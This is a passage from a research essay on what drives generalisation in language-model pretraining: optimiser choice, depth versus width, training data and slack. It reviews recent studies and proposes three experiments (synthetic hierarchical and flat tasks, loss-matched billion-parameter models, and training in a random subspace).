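*Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six separately tuned optimisers, including Adam and Muon. After enough training, changing the optimiser shifted the loss by about the same amount on easy and hard text. The losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by about 0.07 across thousands of batches. Moderate changes to the architecture also shifted the loss by about the same amount on easy and hard text. Training on academic papers or code instead of web pages, however, changed which text was hard, even with the same optimiser.

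The internal representations of models trained with different optimisers nevertheless became less alike as training continued. The uniform shift was weaker on text unlike the training data and disappeared on random tokens. These results support the data-centred account for ordinary prediction, but optimisers could still affect transfer. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) similarly concludes that the optimiser affects how much a model learns per step but not how much it can learn per example.

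### The case for the optimiser

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser helps determine which of the functions an architecture can represent it can learn through training. In one example, small networks that started from the same weights learned three scrambled versions of the handwritten digits one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, which accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW. The Shampoo networks' representations also occupied fewer dimensions.

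The order in which a network learns patterns may also matter. Dragutinović and colleagues tried to get networks trained with Muon to find the structure shared by several tasks. Changing the order of the data did not help, but making the weights learn in a set order did. This result is hard to explain by the data alone, though the tasks were again small and artificial.

The optimiser's bias cannot always be separated from the architecture's. If an optimiser multiplies each update by the size of the weight, a weight of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a weight of 1. Small weights then tend to stay small, and engineers can remove many of them after training. Rewriting each weight as a power of another number counts as a change to the model, yet it has nearly the same effect. Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge this as an objection to giving the optimiser a special role.

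### Deep or wide at the same size

In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) built three families of models, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. Within each family, they added layers and made part of each layer narrower to keep the total size the same. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on tasks that require new combinations of familiar parts. In one test, a model that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence had to interpret it as the object.

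Deeper models usually did better, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. On three of the four tasks, accuracy stopped rising after two to six layers. Because deeper models also predicted ordinary text better, Petty and colleagues repeated the comparison with earlier versions of the deeper models that had the same pretraining loss as the shallow ones, and the deeper models still did better.

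This supports layered abstraction, but depth helped mainly with familiar words in new roles. Even the deepest models failed to handle new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training. One would most expect depth to help there, since layered networks should be good at building larger structures from smaller ones.

Later comparisons seem to conflict. The *Index SLM Technical Report* found that a model with 36 layers did better than an equally large one with 9. But in *The Depth Delusion* (2026), a model with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters reached a test loss of 2.298, compared with 2.417 for a narrower model with 64 layers. Both results could be true if the best depth lies between the extremes. Petty and colleagues found an intermediate best depth in their two smaller model families, at 5 and 12 layers, and it increased with model size.

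A network's shape can also affect loss and transfer differently. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a 64-layer model with a 256-layer model of half the width. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on other tasks. If depth improves transfer more than prediction, studies that measure only loss will underestimate the benefit of depth.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that looped models, which reuse their layers, reason better than ordinary models with the same loss. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (2024) found a similar advantage when models grew during training by copying layers. But sharing or copying weights may itself favour step-by-step methods, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth. *Inside the Loop* (2026) therefore tests whether looped models still do better than ordinary ones that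 apply the same number of layers.

### Proposal 1: two rules of equal length

This experiment would test every combination of optimiser, initial bias and depth on two artificial tasks, one hierarchical and one flat. Both tasks would use random strings of 16 symbols from an alphabet of eight as inputs.

The hierarchical task would be a version of the random hierarchy model. A fixed table maps each of the 64 pairs of symbols to one of eight symbols, which shortens the string from 16 symbols to eight. Three more tables shorten it to four, two and finally one symbol, which is the class. Each table takes $64\times3=192$ bits to specify, so the whole rule takes 768. Researchers could vary the depth of the hierarchy by asking for the symbol that stands for only the first two, four or eight symbols.

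In the flat task, each symbol has a 6-bit score for each position, and the sum of the scores determines the class. This rule takes $16\times8\times6=768$ bits, plus a few for the boundaries between classes. The two rules are therefore about equally long, but only the hierarchical one produces intermediate symbols that later steps can use.

The networks would have two, five or nine layers but equal numbers of parameters. Researchers would train them with SGD or Muon, each tuned separately, starting from several initial biases matched across depths. They would measure how many examples each network needs to reduce its error to a tenth of the error from guessing. To measure transfer, they would change only the last table and count how many examples each network needs to adapt.

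- **Simplicity:** both tasks should need similar numbers of examples, and either a weaker initial bias or Muon should raise the number. If neither does, this account fails here. Researchers must choose their measure of simplicity in advance, because a flat rule could be simpler for a network than its length suggests.
- **Slack:** every sufficiently wide network should fit the training data. The volume hypothesis also predicts similar test errors for SGD and Muon, so a large difference between networks that fit the data perfectly would count against it.
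- **Layers:** extra depth should help much more with the hierarchical rule than with the flat one, and deep networks should adapt quickly to the new table. An equal benefit on both tasks would refute this.
- **Data:** changing the rule should affect all networks about equally. A large difference between shallow and deep networks would refute this.

### Proposal 2: language models matched on loss

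This experiment would test whether the same differences appear in language models. Researchers would train models with about a billion parameters using four optimisers (AdamW, Muon, Shampoo and Nexus), two shapes (12 layers, or 48 layers of half the width) and two collections of text. Three random starts for each combination would give 48 runs. The researchers would save the models often, test every saved version and compare transfer between versions with equal loss on the same held-out text.

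Much smaller models would be cheaper but less informative. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in loss but scored almost the same on other tasks, including several that models of that size can barely do. Even at a billion parameters, the tests should include simple new combinations as well as difficult mathematics. The tests also need enough questions, because chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2 percentage points between two models that each answer about 40% of 1,000 questions correctly.

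The tests should also cover fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models with similar pretraining loss can differ after fine-tuning. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that such comparisons can be distorted by prompt wording and by test questions that leaked into the training data, so the tests should give every model the same new questions in the same format.

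If simplicity explains transfer, then among models with equal loss, those with simpler functions should transfer better, using a measure of simplicity that researchers choose beforehand. Finding no such relationship would refute the version of the account that uses that measure. If layers matter, the deeper models should do better on questions that combine several steps but not on simple recall. This would be refuted if deeper and shallower models did equally well on both. The data-centred account predicts that only the choice of text matters, so repeated large gaps between optimisers on the same text would refute it. Slack predicts only that every combination can reach a low loss, so it would count against slack if some well-tuned combinations repeatedly got stuck at a high loss.

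### Proposal 3: training in fewer directions

The third experiment would limit slack directly by letting training move the weights only along $d$ random directions, as in the work on intrinsic dimension. Researchers would start from random weights and measure training success, test error and transfer as $d$ grows. They would use networks of several widths and depths on the hierarchical task, the flat task and random labels.

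If slack makes training easy, the smallest number of trainable values, $d$, needed to fit the data should depend mainly on the task and hardly rise as the network gets wider. If a network with ten times as many weights needed a $d$ ten times as large, its extra directions would not provide useful slack. Under the volume hypothesis, test error should also stay about the same as $d$ grows, among runs that fit the data perfectly, so a large change would count against that hypothesis.

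The simplicity account predicts that a network needs far fewer trainable numbers to learn a rule than to memorize random labels. With eight classes, each random label contains 3 bits, so 50,000 labels contain 150,000 bits, and storing them takes at least 18,750 numbers of 8 bits each. Either 768-bit rule could in principle fit in 96 such numbers. Gradient descent will need more than 96, but if it needed about as many for the rules as for the random labels, it would not be exploiting the rules' simplicity.

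Researchers could test layered abstraction by comparing random changes spread over all layers with changes to a single layer, using the same $d$. If learning in several layers matters, the spread-out changes should transfer better on the hierarchical task even when both versions fit the training data. Equal transfer would count against that claim. If the data-centred account is right, the required $d$ should vary much more between tasks than between architectures, and the opposite result would refute it.

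Training in a random subspace limits the available solutions, but it also changes the path that training takes, so researchers should repeat each test with several sets of random directions and more than one optimiser. If the required $d$ varied as much between sets of directions as between tasks, the experiment could not separate the explanations.
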